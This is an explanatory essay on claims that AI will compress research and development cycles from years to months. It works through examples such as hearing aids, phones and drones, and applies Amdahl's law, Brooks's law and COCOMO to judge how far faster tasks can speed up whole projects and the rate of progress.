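# Shortening Research and Development Cycles from Years to Months with AI

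## What a research and development cycle is, and the claim that AI will shorten it

Research and development (R&D) is the work of discovering new things and turning them into products, treatments and methods that people can use. Most of it proceeds in generations. A team builds one version of a chip, a vaccine or a program, learns what went wrong with it, and starts on the next. An R&D cycle is one full pass, from an idea through design, building and testing to a result that the next pass can build on. In many industries a cycle takes years. Several heads of AI companies, and some researchers outside them, now predict that AI will cut those years to months. Others make a related but different prediction, that AI will fit decades of progress into a few years.

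### One product, from idea to release

Suppose a hearing aid company's customers complain that the battery dies before bedtime (the company and the numbers are invented). Engineers spend eight months looking for a way to make the device's chip use less power, then a year designing a new model around it. Prototypes take six months. Testing takes fourteen, because people have to wear the device long enough to reveal its faults and a regulator has to clear it. The factory then needs eight months for tooling and trial batches. Once the model goes on sale, the engineers learn from returns and complaints what to fix next time.

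The *lead time* is the 48 months from the start of work to the first sale. The company runs two teams on staggered schedules, so its *release interval*, the time between new models, is two years rather than four. The *replacement interval* is the time between a customer's purchases. A customer who buys a new hearing aid every six years skips two of every three models.

Staggering lets the company release a new product every two years, but it still takes four years to turn a lesson from one product into a better one. When one team's model goes on sale, the other team is halfway through its own, and complaints come too late to change the basic design. The company has to wait until the model after that to act on them. A third team would let the company release a product every sixteen months, but applying a lesson would take just as long.

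If the new model runs for 24 hours on a charge and the old one ran for 20, the *gain per cycle* is 1.2. The gain is always on a chosen measure, here battery life, and the same model may be no better in a noisy restaurant. A gain of 1.2 every two years comes to a little under 10% a year. *Research productivity* is that rate of improvement divided by the research effort behind it. If the company needs 100 engineers to achieve that rate today and 200 a decade from now, research productivity will have halved, even though the product is improving just as fast.

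### Agents, training runs and post-training

Most of the predictions concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of task. Developers build such a system with a *training run*, a huge computation that adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a neural network until the network performs well. A training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Developers then improve the model with a shorter stage of training called *post-training*. Since early 2025, a growing share of the gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This can shorten the cycle, because a company can release a better model without repeating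 the long training run.

An *AI agent* is a system that acts with limited human oversight. For example, a coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. In 2023, the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds. Chan and colleagues write that by September 2026 the best systems could complete tasks that take an expert hours to days.

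### The predictions

Kevin Weil, then vice president for science at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the claim most plainly at a Cisco conference on February 3, 2026. He said that if AI let people do the next 25 years of science in five, they would have "the technology and the science of 2050" in 2030 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*). As evidence, he said that since Christmas AI had helped solve 11 of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Terence Tao, who verified such solutions, called them "lowest hanging fruit".

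That objection has become less convincing. By June, Weil (2026), in *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge*, was discussing models that solve problems beyond what anyone knows. But success in mathematics is still weak evidence that AI will shorten the development of hearing aids. A proof needs no prototype, trial or factory, so mathematics is the field where faster thinking comes closest to speeding up the whole process.

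Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already made a stronger claim about biology. He predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would deliver in five to ten years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100, and called this the "compressed 21st century". That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

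Amodei estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene editor CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He argues that if talent is scarce, a vast supply of it should multiply the rate of discovery by ten or more. Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, describes all this as educated guesswork, which is accurate. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The same essay calls on companies to slow the improvement of AI models, arguing that AI had been advancing "drastically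 faster" since about the summer.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the claim from biology to technology as a whole, arguing that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The first moon landing would come in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would follow the discovery of nuclear fission by about 200 days.

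Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the models become about ten times cheaper to run. This growth hardly affects the total while AI does little research, but once AI matches the human contribution, which they think likely within two decades, AI's contribution will soon be far larger. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, or nearly double every year. This calculation allows for discoveries getting harder over time and for researchers working simultaneously getting in one another's way.

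To account for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the two authors round the required increase in research effort up to 1,000-fold, then multiply it by ten. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, research effort rises ten-million-fold, a thousand times more than the 10,000-fold they need. That margin depends heavily on the factor of ten, which is an assumption with no measurement behind it. If an experiment takes two years because the thing it measures takes two years to happen, a thousandfold surplus of thinking will not produce the result sooner, although it may help someone find a different experiment.

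The claim that years of research will literally become months is about AI research itself. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month" once AI speeds up the work of improving AI. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines.

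The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) describes this goal alongside the company's own hope of compressing decades into years. Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich lead a campaign to make American science ten times faster by 2030, which OpenAI supports in *Speeding Up Science*.

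| Who | Prediction or goal | Implied speed-up | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Weil | 25 years in 5 | 5 times | Science |
| Amodei | 50–100 years in 5–10 | About 10 times | Biology and medicine, once powerful AI exists |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 100 years in under 10 | More than 10 times | Technology as a whole, once AI matches human research effort |
| Altman | 10 years in a year or a month | 10 or 120 times | AI research |
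| Rounds and Heinrich | "10x faster" by 2030 | 10 times | American science |
| Genesis Mission | Double productivity within a decade | 2 times | American research |

### Faster tasks, shorter cycles, faster progress

"Compressing" research can mean that a task takes less time, that a whole cycle takes less time, or that a technology improves at a higher rate. People easily switch between these meanings, as OpenAI did with a single event in December 2025. It advertised the event with the ambition to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5", which is about the rate of progress, and afterwards summarised the discussion in terms of "tighter cycles of hypothesis and test", which is about the length of a cycle.

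Evidence about individual tasks is the easiest to find. According to Buntz, the drug company Novo Nordisk reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to cut the drafting of clinical study reports from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Buntz adds that expert review is often the bottleneck. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. Removing ten weeks would shorten that by less than 3%, and only if everyone else had been waiting for the report.

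The same applies to the hearing-aid company. If AI cut its design stage from twelve months to three, the lead time would fall from 48 months to 39, but it would stay at 48 if the clinic that runs the wearers' trial had no room before the original date. Faster tasks can even lengthen a cycle if they send more projects to a later stage than it can handle, since each project then waits longer. Amodei expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, and warns that without reform they will "jam or overload" the regulatory system.

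OpenAI has at times been careful about this claim. Its *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) describes a change in human immune cells that scientists had spent months trying to explain. The model identified the likely mechanism within minutes and suggested an experiment that confirmed it. Yet OpenAI claimed only that GPT-5 could shorten "parts of the research workflow", and acknowledged that turning the right idea into a product or treatment can take years. Most of that time goes to trials, approvals and manufacturing, where even the much stronger models released since then help only indirectly.

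Shorter cycles do not guarantee faster progress. Suppose the hearing-aid company releases a model every year instead of every two, but each one adds 8% to battery life instead of 20%. After two years, battery life has improved by about 17%, compared with 20% on the old schedule, so progress has slowed even though the company launches twice as many models. This could happen because each team has less time to find anything new, because the easy power savings are gone, or because engineers cut testing short and spend part of the next cycle on repairs.

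Conversely, a technology can improve faster without shorter cycles if each cycle brings a bigger gain or many more projects run in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade is an average over all fields. They say it could happen with no progress in medicine or particle physics if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced far enough, in which case patients would not get new drugs any sooner.

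Amodei's argument also relies on work done in parallel. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both imply at least 100 times the normal pace. The difference is how many experiments can follow one another. Each takes a certain time and some have to wait for the results of others, so very few can be done in sequence in a single year, however many laboratories run at once.

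For medicine, though, the forecast needs a shorter cycle as well as parallel work. At seven to eight years per drug, a decade allows only one pass through the regulators, and Amodei counts on "a few tries". He therefore assumes that a drug that works very well could go from start to finish in about a year. His precedent is the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which won approval in nine months during a pandemic.

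## The comparison with yearly phone upgrades

Suppose a phone maker releases a new model every September, each 20% faster than the last. Now suppose AI takes over the work behind each model, from early research to final testing, and the next one is ready in a month. The model due the next September goes on sale this October instead. By the following July, buyers can get the phone that would otherwise have taken ten years to arrive.

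This thought experiment makes "years into months" easy to picture, but it assumes that a phone developed in one month would improve on its predecessor as much as one developed in twelve.

### Turning gains and cycle times into a rate

If each cycle takes *T* years and multiplies performance by *G*, then *t* years contain *t* ÷ *T* cycles, and performance over that time multiplies by *G* raised to the power *t* ÷ *T*. The natural logarithm (ln) turns repeated multiplication into addition, so every cycle adds the same amount, ln(*G*). Dividing by the length of the cycle gives the amount added per year:

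*rate of progress = ln(gain per cycle) ÷ cycle time*

If phones get 20% faster each year, the rate is ln(1.2) ÷ 1, or about 0.18 a year, and after ten years they are 6.2 times as fast. If the same 20% gain arrives every month, the rate is twelve times higher, about 2.2 a year, and phones become 8.9 times as fast in a single year. After ten years they would be about three billion times as fast, which is a good reason to doubt that the monthly gain could stay at 20% for long.

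If each monthly model is only 1.5% better than the last, twelve of them add up to the same 20% a year as before. The company launches more phones, but they don't improve any faster.

| Gain in each monthly model | Performance after a year | Rate compared with 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.9 times | 12 times as fast |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 6.3 times as fast |
| 5% | 1.8 times | 3.2 times as fast |
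| 1.5% | 1.2 times | About the same |
| 1% | 1.13 times | About two-thirds as fast |

Monthly models could each deliver less than half the gain of a yearly upgrade and still triple the rate of progress. But if each model improved on the last by less than about 1.5%, progress would be slower than with yearly upgrades.

### Why a monthly model might improve less

Each yearly phone upgrade combines many improvements that were ready at different times. If the company instead released them monthly as they became ready, it would split one large upgrade into twelve smaller ones, but the total improvement over the year would be the same. AI speeds up progress only if it helps the company develop improvements faster.

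Some of the improvements in a new phone come from outside the company that sells it. One example is the processor in the iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple released in September 2026. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Benchmarks Reveal Speed of A20 Pro* (2026), the chip is made with a 2-nanometre process and has 50% more memory bandwidth than its predecessor, so it can move data to and from memory faster. A chip manufacturer takes years to develop a new process, so a phone maker with a monthly schedule would use the same one in model after model while it waited for the next.

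Each release also requires some work that takes the same amount of time however small the change. Suppose tooling, certification and a trial batch take three weeks for every model. A company that releases one phone a year has 49 weeks left to improve it, while a company that releases one every month has about 16 weeks a year. Its engineers would have to work about three times as fast to make the same progress in a year. AI might shorten the three weeks too, unless the company has to wait for a certification laboratory.

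Some faults also take time to appear. If a folding phone's hinge tends to fail after six months of use, a manufacturer that releases a new phone every month will have released six more models with the same hinge before the first complaints arrive. Manufacturers do test hinges in machines that fold them thousands of times a day, but these tests only reveal faults that someone thought to test for.

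Shorter cycles can also help a company learn more. A manufacturer that moves a button to the wrong place can correct it after a month instead of a year. When each model contains only a few changes, it is also easier to tell which ones buyers disliked. The gain per month may therefore be more than a twelfth of the yearly gain. It should shrink least for features where users notice a change at once, such as menus or camera controls, and most for batteries and hinges.

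### Releasing more often without learning sooner

The thought experiment has one model finished before work on the next begins. Real companies overlap them, as the hearing-aid company did with its two teams. *Little's law*, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives the amount of overlap. It applies to any steady flow: the average number of items inside a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they spend there. If 30 customers an hour enter a café and each stays for 20 minutes, the café holds ten customers on average. For products, this becomes:

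*generations in progress = lead time ÷ release interval*

If a phone takes three years to develop and its maker releases a new one every year, the maker has three generations in progress at any time. Work on the 2029 model starts as the 2026 model goes on sale, when the 2027 and 2028 models are already under way. The 2029 model is therefore the first whose basic design can reflect complaints about the 2026 model. AI chip makers now also release new products yearly, and they overlap their generations in the same way.

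The company could release a new model every month without making any project faster. It would need 36 generations in development at once, and presumably about twelve times as many engineers. Lessons would still take three years to reach a product, and 35 models would go on sale in the meantime.

If phones improved only through lessons from buyers, the extra teams would not speed up progress. Under the yearly schedule, each phone builds on the one from three years before. At a gain of 20% a year, it is better than that phone by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.73. With 36 teams, each phone still builds on one from three years before and improves on it by the same factor. Spread over 36 monthly models, that is a gain of 1.5% each, which is the break-even figure.

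This calculation is too pessimistic for a real company. Engineers can fit some lessons into a half-finished model, and software updates can fix phones that people already own. Extra teams also have their own ideas to share. But the calculation shows why a short release interval is poor evidence of fast development. A company releasing a phone every month with only three generations in progress would need AI to cut the lead time from 36 months to three. For engineers to apply the lessons from each phone to the very next one, the lead time would have to be a month at most.

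### How fast phones have actually improved

Apple's most expensive phones have kept to a yearly schedule. AppleInsider's *Apple and Samsung are battling for smartphone speed supremacy* dates the launch of the iPhone 17 family to September 9, 2025, and Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro the following September. The standard iPhone 18 did not appear with it, and MacRumors' *Apple Skipping iPhone 18 This Year* (2026) reported that it was not expected until around March 2027, about 18 months after the iPhone 17. Mogg (2026), in *Here's Why Apple Is Waiting Until 2027 To Release The iPhone 18*, suggests that the wait may be part of a much bigger change in how Apple launches phones. The later date does not show that Apple's engineers slowed down by half a year, because companies choose release dates partly for commercial reasons and the more advanced phone arrived on time.

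A better measure of progress is the Geekbench score, which comes from a program that times a phone's processor on a standard set of tasks. The single-core score uses one of the processor's cores, and the multi-core score uses all of them. EveryMac.com's *All iPhone Pro Benchmarks* (2026) averages the scores that users submit, after removing outliers. These are its figures for Geekbench 6, with the gain over the previous year's phone:

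| Year | Model | Single-core score | Gain | Multi-core score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | iPhone 11 Pro | 1,711 | – | 3,809 | – |
| 2020 | iPhone 12 Pro | 2,084 | 22% | 4,744 | 25% |
| 2021 | iPhone 13 Pro | 2,341 | 12% | 5,735 | 21% |
| 2022 | iPhone 14 Pro | 2,624 | 12% | 6,696 | 17% |
| 2023 | iPhone 15 Pro | 2,878 | 10% | 7,103 | 6% |
| 2024 | iPhone 16 Pro | 3,307 | 15% | 8,088 | 14% |
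| 2025 | iPhone 17 Pro | 3,765 | 14% | 9,735 | 20% |
| 2026 | iPhone 18 Pro | 4,695 | 25% | 12,521 | 29% |

Over the seven years, the single-core score rose 2.7-fold, or 15.5% a year, and the multi-core score 3.3-fold, or 18.5% a year. The 20% in the thought experiment is therefore a little high but realistic.

Apple released one of these phones every year, so the release interval explains none of the variation in the table. The processor's single-core performance, for example, improved by 10% in 2023 and 25% in 2026.

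The rate also depends on the test. EveryMac.com lists scores from three versions of Geekbench for the phones of 2019 to 2025. The same processors' single-core scores rose by 12.4% a year on version 5, 13.3% on version 4 and 14.0% on version 6. Other parts of the phone improve at different rates. MacRumors reported early results in which the iPhone 18 Pro's graphics were 38% to 40% faster than its predecessor's, but warned that benchmarks never fully match performance in real use.

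### Why people keep their phones longer

Phone owners have not upgraded more often as processors have become faster. SellCell's *How Often Do People Upgrade Their Phone?* puts the average replacement interval worldwide at 2.4 years in 2013 and 3.7 years in 2022. SellCell is a phone-trading business, but its figures for 2023 and 2024 are within about a month of those from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm. Counterpoint's *Smartphone Replacement Cycle Forecast* puts the peak global replacement interval at 43.4 months (3.6 years) in 2023, reports a slight fall to 43.0 months in 2024, and projects 40.4 months by 2029.

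In the United States, the interval between phone upgrades was still growing in 2026. Assurant, an insurer that also runs trade-in programmes, tracks the age of the phones that people hand in. InsuranceNewsNet's *Average age of smartphones turned in through trade in and upgrade programs* reported that in the second quarter of 2022, the average iPhone was 3.51 years old and the average Android phone 3.62. Four years later the figures were 4.03 and 3.76, according to Assurant's *Mobile Trade-In and Upgrade Industry Trends* (2026), and the iPhone average had passed four years for the first time. These averages leave out phones that people keep in a drawer or give to a relative, so they only approximate how long people wait to upgrade.

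TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Replacement Rate* attributes the long decline in North American upgrades to better phones, higher costs and fewer compelling new features. Android Authority's *Survey says the days of annual flagship smartphone upgrades are numbered* (2026) gives Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra as an example of a phone with few compelling new features. It gained a display that hides its contents from onlookers, but few other tangible improvements over the previous year's model.

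The technology writer Om Malik goes further in *AI models are having their iPhone moment. What's Next?* and says that the yearly improvements themselves shrank. He says each new iPhone was obviously better than the last for the first few years, and then phones became good enough. That fits what many owners say about their phones, but it does not fit the processor scores, where the latest gain is the largest in the series. More likely, processors kept improving at tasks most owners no longer wait for. If a message already opens instantly, its reader won't notice a processor that is 25% faster.

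Waiting longer also makes each upgrade bigger. Someone who replaced an iPhone 14 Pro with an iPhone 18 Pro after four years got a processor 1.8 times as fast and skipped three models. If Apple released a model every month and this person still waited four years, they would skip 47 models. As long as replacement intervals stay constant, the phones in use improve at the same rate as the phones in shops, but with a delay. With four-year intervals and purchases spread evenly over time, the average phone in use is two years old.

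If phones improved by 20% a month, people might replace them more often than every four years. A four-year-old phone would be more than 6,000 times slower than a new one, and new software would probably not run on it. But at 1.5% a month, the only change for buyers would be more frequent launches.

### Ten years of Moore's Law in 20 minutes

Conffab's *Happy birthday to the BBC In Our Time podcast* (2024) quotes a November 2024 post in which the technologist Matt Webb equated the speedup he got from AI on one project with about ten years of Moore's Law. Webb had built a website for exploring about 1,000 episodes of a BBC radio programme. The tedious part was extracting the guests, reading lists and summaries from pages that presented them in many different ways. Using OpenAI's GPT-3 model instead of writing the code by hand cut four days of development to 20 minutes. To illustrate the comparison,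 he invited readers to imagine the iPhone coming out in 1997 instead of 2007.

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or every 18 months in a popular version. Cutting four eight-hour working days (1,920 minutes) to 20 minutes is a 96-fold speed-up, or 6.6 doublings. These would take 9.9 years at 18 months each, which is almost exactly Webb's figure, or 13 years at two years each. If the four days are counted as 24 hours each, the speed-up is 288-fold and would take 12 or 16 years. Webb's arithmetic is therefore sound, and the estimate is, if anything, low.

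The comparison is much less sound as a statement about how much computers had improved, because transistor counts don't measure speed. The single-core speed of iPhone processors rose 15.5% a year. At that rate, a 96-fold improvement would take about 32 years, and ten years would bring only a 4.2-fold improvement. A faster processor would also have done little for Webb's original problem, because a person would have spent the four days working out what code to write.

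The 20 minutes also cover only the writing of the code. Webb says the program then ran overnight, so a four-day job was ready the next morning. That is roughly a fourfold speed-up, equal to three years of Moore's Law with a doubling every 18 months. The speed-up for the whole website was smaller still, since extraction was only one step in building it.

Another difference is that Webb's speed-up with GPT-3 happened once, on one task, while Moore's Law describes repeated doublings. To match that rate over the next ten years, Webb would have to cut the 20 minutes to about 12 seconds. A single speed-up is not enough to predict how soon the next will come.

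The 1997 iPhone has the same problem on a larger scale. Ten extra years of processor development would not have been enough to make it useful, because it also needed touch screens, batteries and mobile networks, which other companies were developing on their own schedules. Malik attributes the early iPhones' rapid improvement partly to better cameras and screens, faster mobile data and app stores, only some of which were Apple's own work.

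### From phones to AI models

In *AI Progress In Cell Phones (Shortpost)*, the blogger affablyevil uses phones to convey how fast AI itself is improving. The post starts with the IBM Simon of 1994, an early smartphone with a single 16-megahertz core. Thirty years later, the iPhone 16 had six cores, the fastest running at 4,000 megahertz. The blogger estimates that phones became about 1,000 times better in that time, then says that the computation used to train OpenAI's models grew 1,000-fold in the three years between ChatGPT's first release and GPT-5, and asks readers to imagine phones going from the Simon to the iPhone 16 in three years.

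The post's figures show growth from 3 × 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations, which is about 330-fold, or roughly sevenfold a year rather than tenfold. A deeper flaw is that the post compares what a phone's processor can do with how much computation a developer used to train an AI model. A company can multiply training computation by buying more chips, without making any discovery. Training computation is closer to the cost of developing a phone than to the phone's speed, and it does not measure how much better the resulting model is.

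Malik rejects the phone comparison for another reason. People have started to react to new AI models with as little excitement as they do to new iPhones, but Malik thinks AI's abilities are still improving at an accelerating pace. Malik prefers a comparison with optical fibre. Engineers learned to send many colours of light down one strand, each carrying its own data, and fibre laid in the 1980s now carries data 645 times faster than it did 20 years ago, without being replaced. That is an improvement of 38% a year, more than twice the rate for iPhone processors.

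In this respect AI models resemble fibre more than phones. A company can install a new model on its own servers, often only months after releasing the last, and users get it without buying anything. If people buy a phone every four years, they wait two years on average to get a better one after its release. With AI models, that wait largely disappears. The tooling and trial batches largely disappear too, but the company still has to train and test the model, and it still needs chips from factories that work to longer schedules.

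The phone comparison also leaves out that an AI model can help develop its successor by writing code and running experiments, while a faster phone gives engineers little help in designing the next one. Each AI release may therefore change how long the following one takes. The formula still works for any single cycle, but there is no longer a reason to expect the cycle time to stay the same.

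## How far extra or faster researchers shorten a project

How much AI shortens a cycle depends on which stages it speeds up. In an invented example, a company needs 24 months to develop a delivery drone: nine for design, three for prototypes, eight for flight tests, and four for preparing the factory. If AI made design ten times as fast, that stage would take 0.9 months and the whole project would take 15.9. If AI finished the design instantly, the project would still take 15 months, because the other stages would take as long as before.

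### Amdahl's law

This limit is called Amdahl's law, after a short paper in which Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, questioned the plan to speed up computers by connecting many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers ran were "housekeeping", such as managing data, and seemed to have to run in order. Amdahl thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The whole computation could therefore run only five to seven times as fast, however many processors shared the remaining work.

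Amdahl's paper contains no equation. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the usual one, which in terms of a project becomes:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)*

Here *s* is the share of the original time that stays the same, and *N* is how many times faster the rest becomes. For the drone, *s* is 15 ÷ 24, or 0.625. Designing ten times as fast makes the whole cycle 1.5 times as fast, and no increase in design speed can make it more than 1.6 times as fast. For the lead time to fall from 24 months to 2.4, the stages that AI leaves unchanged could take at most 2.4 months, even if everything else were instantaneous.

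Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, scheduled software projects by a rule of thumb he gives in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. On that schedule, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would make the project only 1.2 times as fast. Current AI systems also help with planning and testing, so they could save more time.

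Gustafson objected to how people were using Amdahl's law. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had run three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of each program had to run in sequence, which by Amdahl's formula should have limited the speed-up to between 110 and 200 times. They reported speed-ups of more than 1,000. The speed-ups exceeded the limit because people with a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, and the sequential part hardly grows. Gustafson therefore compared the machine with a single processor working on the bigger problem.

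The drone company's engineers could likewise spend the full nine months using AI to compare thousands of designs, instead of finishing one design in 0.9 months. The lead time would stay at 24 months, but each drone might improve more on the last. If the usual gain per cycle is 20%, raising it to 34% would speed up progress as much as cutting design time to zero. Amdahl's law doesn't cap the gain per cycle, because it only limits how much a company can shorten the cycle.

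### What happens to the other stages

Once AI has made design ten times as fast, flight tests take up half of the drone's lead time instead of a third. It then makes more sense to look for savings in the flight tests than in design, because cutting the tests by a tenth would save 0.8 months, as much as making design another ten times faster.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes two systems that have moved the bottleneck in biomedical research. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin took hours to do reading, hypothesis-writing and data interpretation that usually take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness, but testing whether it works in patients still requires a full-length clinical trial.

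A company can attack the remaining stages too. Here is how the drone's lead time might fall, in months:

| Change, added to those above it | Design | Prototypes | Flight tests | Factory | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| AI makes design ten times as fast | 0.9 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15.9 |
| Simulation replaces half of the flight tests | 0.9 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11.9 |
| The factory prepares during the tests | 0.9 | 3 | 4 | 4, at the same time | 7.9 |

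Together, the last two changes save almost as much time as AI did in the design stage, but both have drawbacks. A simulator predicts only what its builders knew how to model, and they need real flights to check it. If nobody has modelled ice forming on the propellers, the company will learn about the problem when customers report it.

Preparing the factory early is a bet that the tests will go well. Suppose the tooling costs $2 million, and there is a one in four chance that the tests reveal a fault that makes it useless. The company saves four months if the tests go well and loses $2 million if they don't, so on average it pays $500,000 to save three months. Running several tests at once is a similar bet, because the company needs more prototypes and may have to repeat every test if one leads to a design change.

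Skipping tests is at first the cheapest way to shorten a project. Brooks warned that teams that can't meet a deadline often rush the design and leave testing incomplete without admitting it. They then discover the faults near or after the delivery date, when repairs cost the most.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where a central disagreement was whether bottlenecks of this kind will hold back AI research. Some participants, reasoning from Amdahl's law, expected progress to stay at a manageable pace because people would still have to devise whole research programmes even if AI automated coding and experiments. Others expected AI to remove each bottleneck soon after it appeared, with the speed-up growing from 10 to 100 to 1,000 times. A third possibility is that progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Amdahl's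 formula can't be used to settle the disagreement, because the share of work that AI doesn't speed up is one of its inputs.

In an economic model from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. The share of tasks AI performs surely differs a great deal between mathematics and medicine. For AI research, Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs will limit progress.

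### Why more people save so little time

Even in a stage that more people could speed up, hiring them often helps less than managers expect. Brooks's best-known example starts with three programmers who plan to do 12 person-months of work in four months, where a person-month is the work one person does in a month. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, so they have two months left to do nine person-months of work.

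The manager adds two programmers. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress, and seven person-months of work remain at the end of it. Five people would need another 1.4 months to do that work. But they also have to divide it differently and test it for longer, and Brooks concludes that they finish after five months, as late as the original three would have alone.

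This is the reasoning behind *Brooks's law*: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, and his own example supports a weaker claim. Without the time lost to redividing the work and extra testing, the larger team would finish after 4.4 months, which is late but still sooner than the five months the original team would need.

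The work of communicating grows faster than the team. If everyone's part has to fit with everyone else's, *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs to coordinate, so three people make three pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Some work can't be divided at all. Brooks compares it to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. He says much of debugging must also be done in sequence, because programmers have to fix one fault before they can see the next.

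The software engineer Barry Boehm tried to put numbers on the relationship between work and time. In 1981 he published COCOMO, a model for estimating the cost and length of software projects. QSM's *The Impossible Region, Revisited* gives its rule for a normal schedule as:

*months = 2.5 × the cube root of the person-months of work*

A project with 1,000 person-months of work should therefore take about 25 months, with an average of 40 people. The exponent in Boehm's model depended on the kind of project. It was 0.38 rather than one-third for small teams writing familiar kinds of program, which gives about 34 months with an average of 29 people. A company could not finish in a month by hiring 1,000 people in either case.

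The rule also suggests what might happen if AI reduced the amount of work. If a project's duration scales with the cube root of its person-months, a project that needs a tenth of the person-months takes a little under half the time. But the rule describes teams made up entirely of people, and it may not hold when AI does some of the work.

A company can beat the normal schedule only to a limited extent. According to *Using the PNR Curve to Convert Effort to Schedule* (2023), Boehm examined more than 750 projects that tried to do so, and none finished in less than 75% of the optimal time. He called schedules shorter than that the "Impossible Region".

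The limit looks softer in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed the 161 projects behind a later version of COCOMO. Managers had described 99 of these projects as having a normal schedule, but 19 of the 99 finished in less than 77% of the time the model predicted. Either these teams did what should have been nearly impossible, or the model had overestimated how long their projects would normally take.

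There is stronger evidence that rushing a project increases the total work. In the later version of COCOMO, finishing in 75% of the normal time takes 43% more work, up from 23% in the original. A company would therefore need nearly twice as many people to cut the schedule by a quarter. Even 43% may be too low. Among the dozen or so projects whose managers reported the tightest schedules, Yang and colleagues found that the median project took 94% more work than the model predicted without adjusting for the tight schedule, or 62% more in a later version of the database.

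Finishing a project sooner also costs more outside software. In the early 1970s, the economist Edwin Mansfield and several colleagues estimated how the cost of industrial innovations depended on the time firms took to develop them, and found that each further month saved tended to cost more than the last. To finish sooner, a firm has to start several approaches before it knows which will work, and begin later stages before it has the results of earlier ones.

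In 1989 the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool coined the term *time compression diseconomies* for cases where doubling every input except time does not produce the same result in half the time. They gave the example of business students, who may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year one even if the school doubles everything else. They also thought that a firm builds more know-how by spending on research at a steady rate for some years than by spending at twice that rate for half as long.

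### A hundred copies or one researcher a hundred times faster

Economists who model research usually combine these problems into one number, λ (lambda), for the *stepping-on-toes effect*. If research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, then a λ of 1 means that doubling the researchers doubles the output. With a lower value they duplicate some of one another's work or get in one another's way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75. The choice matters most when the number of researchers grows enormously, as it could with AI:

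| Increase in researchers | Increase in output if λ is 0.75 | Increase in output if λ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 32 times | 4 times |
| 1 million times | 32,000 times | 63 times |

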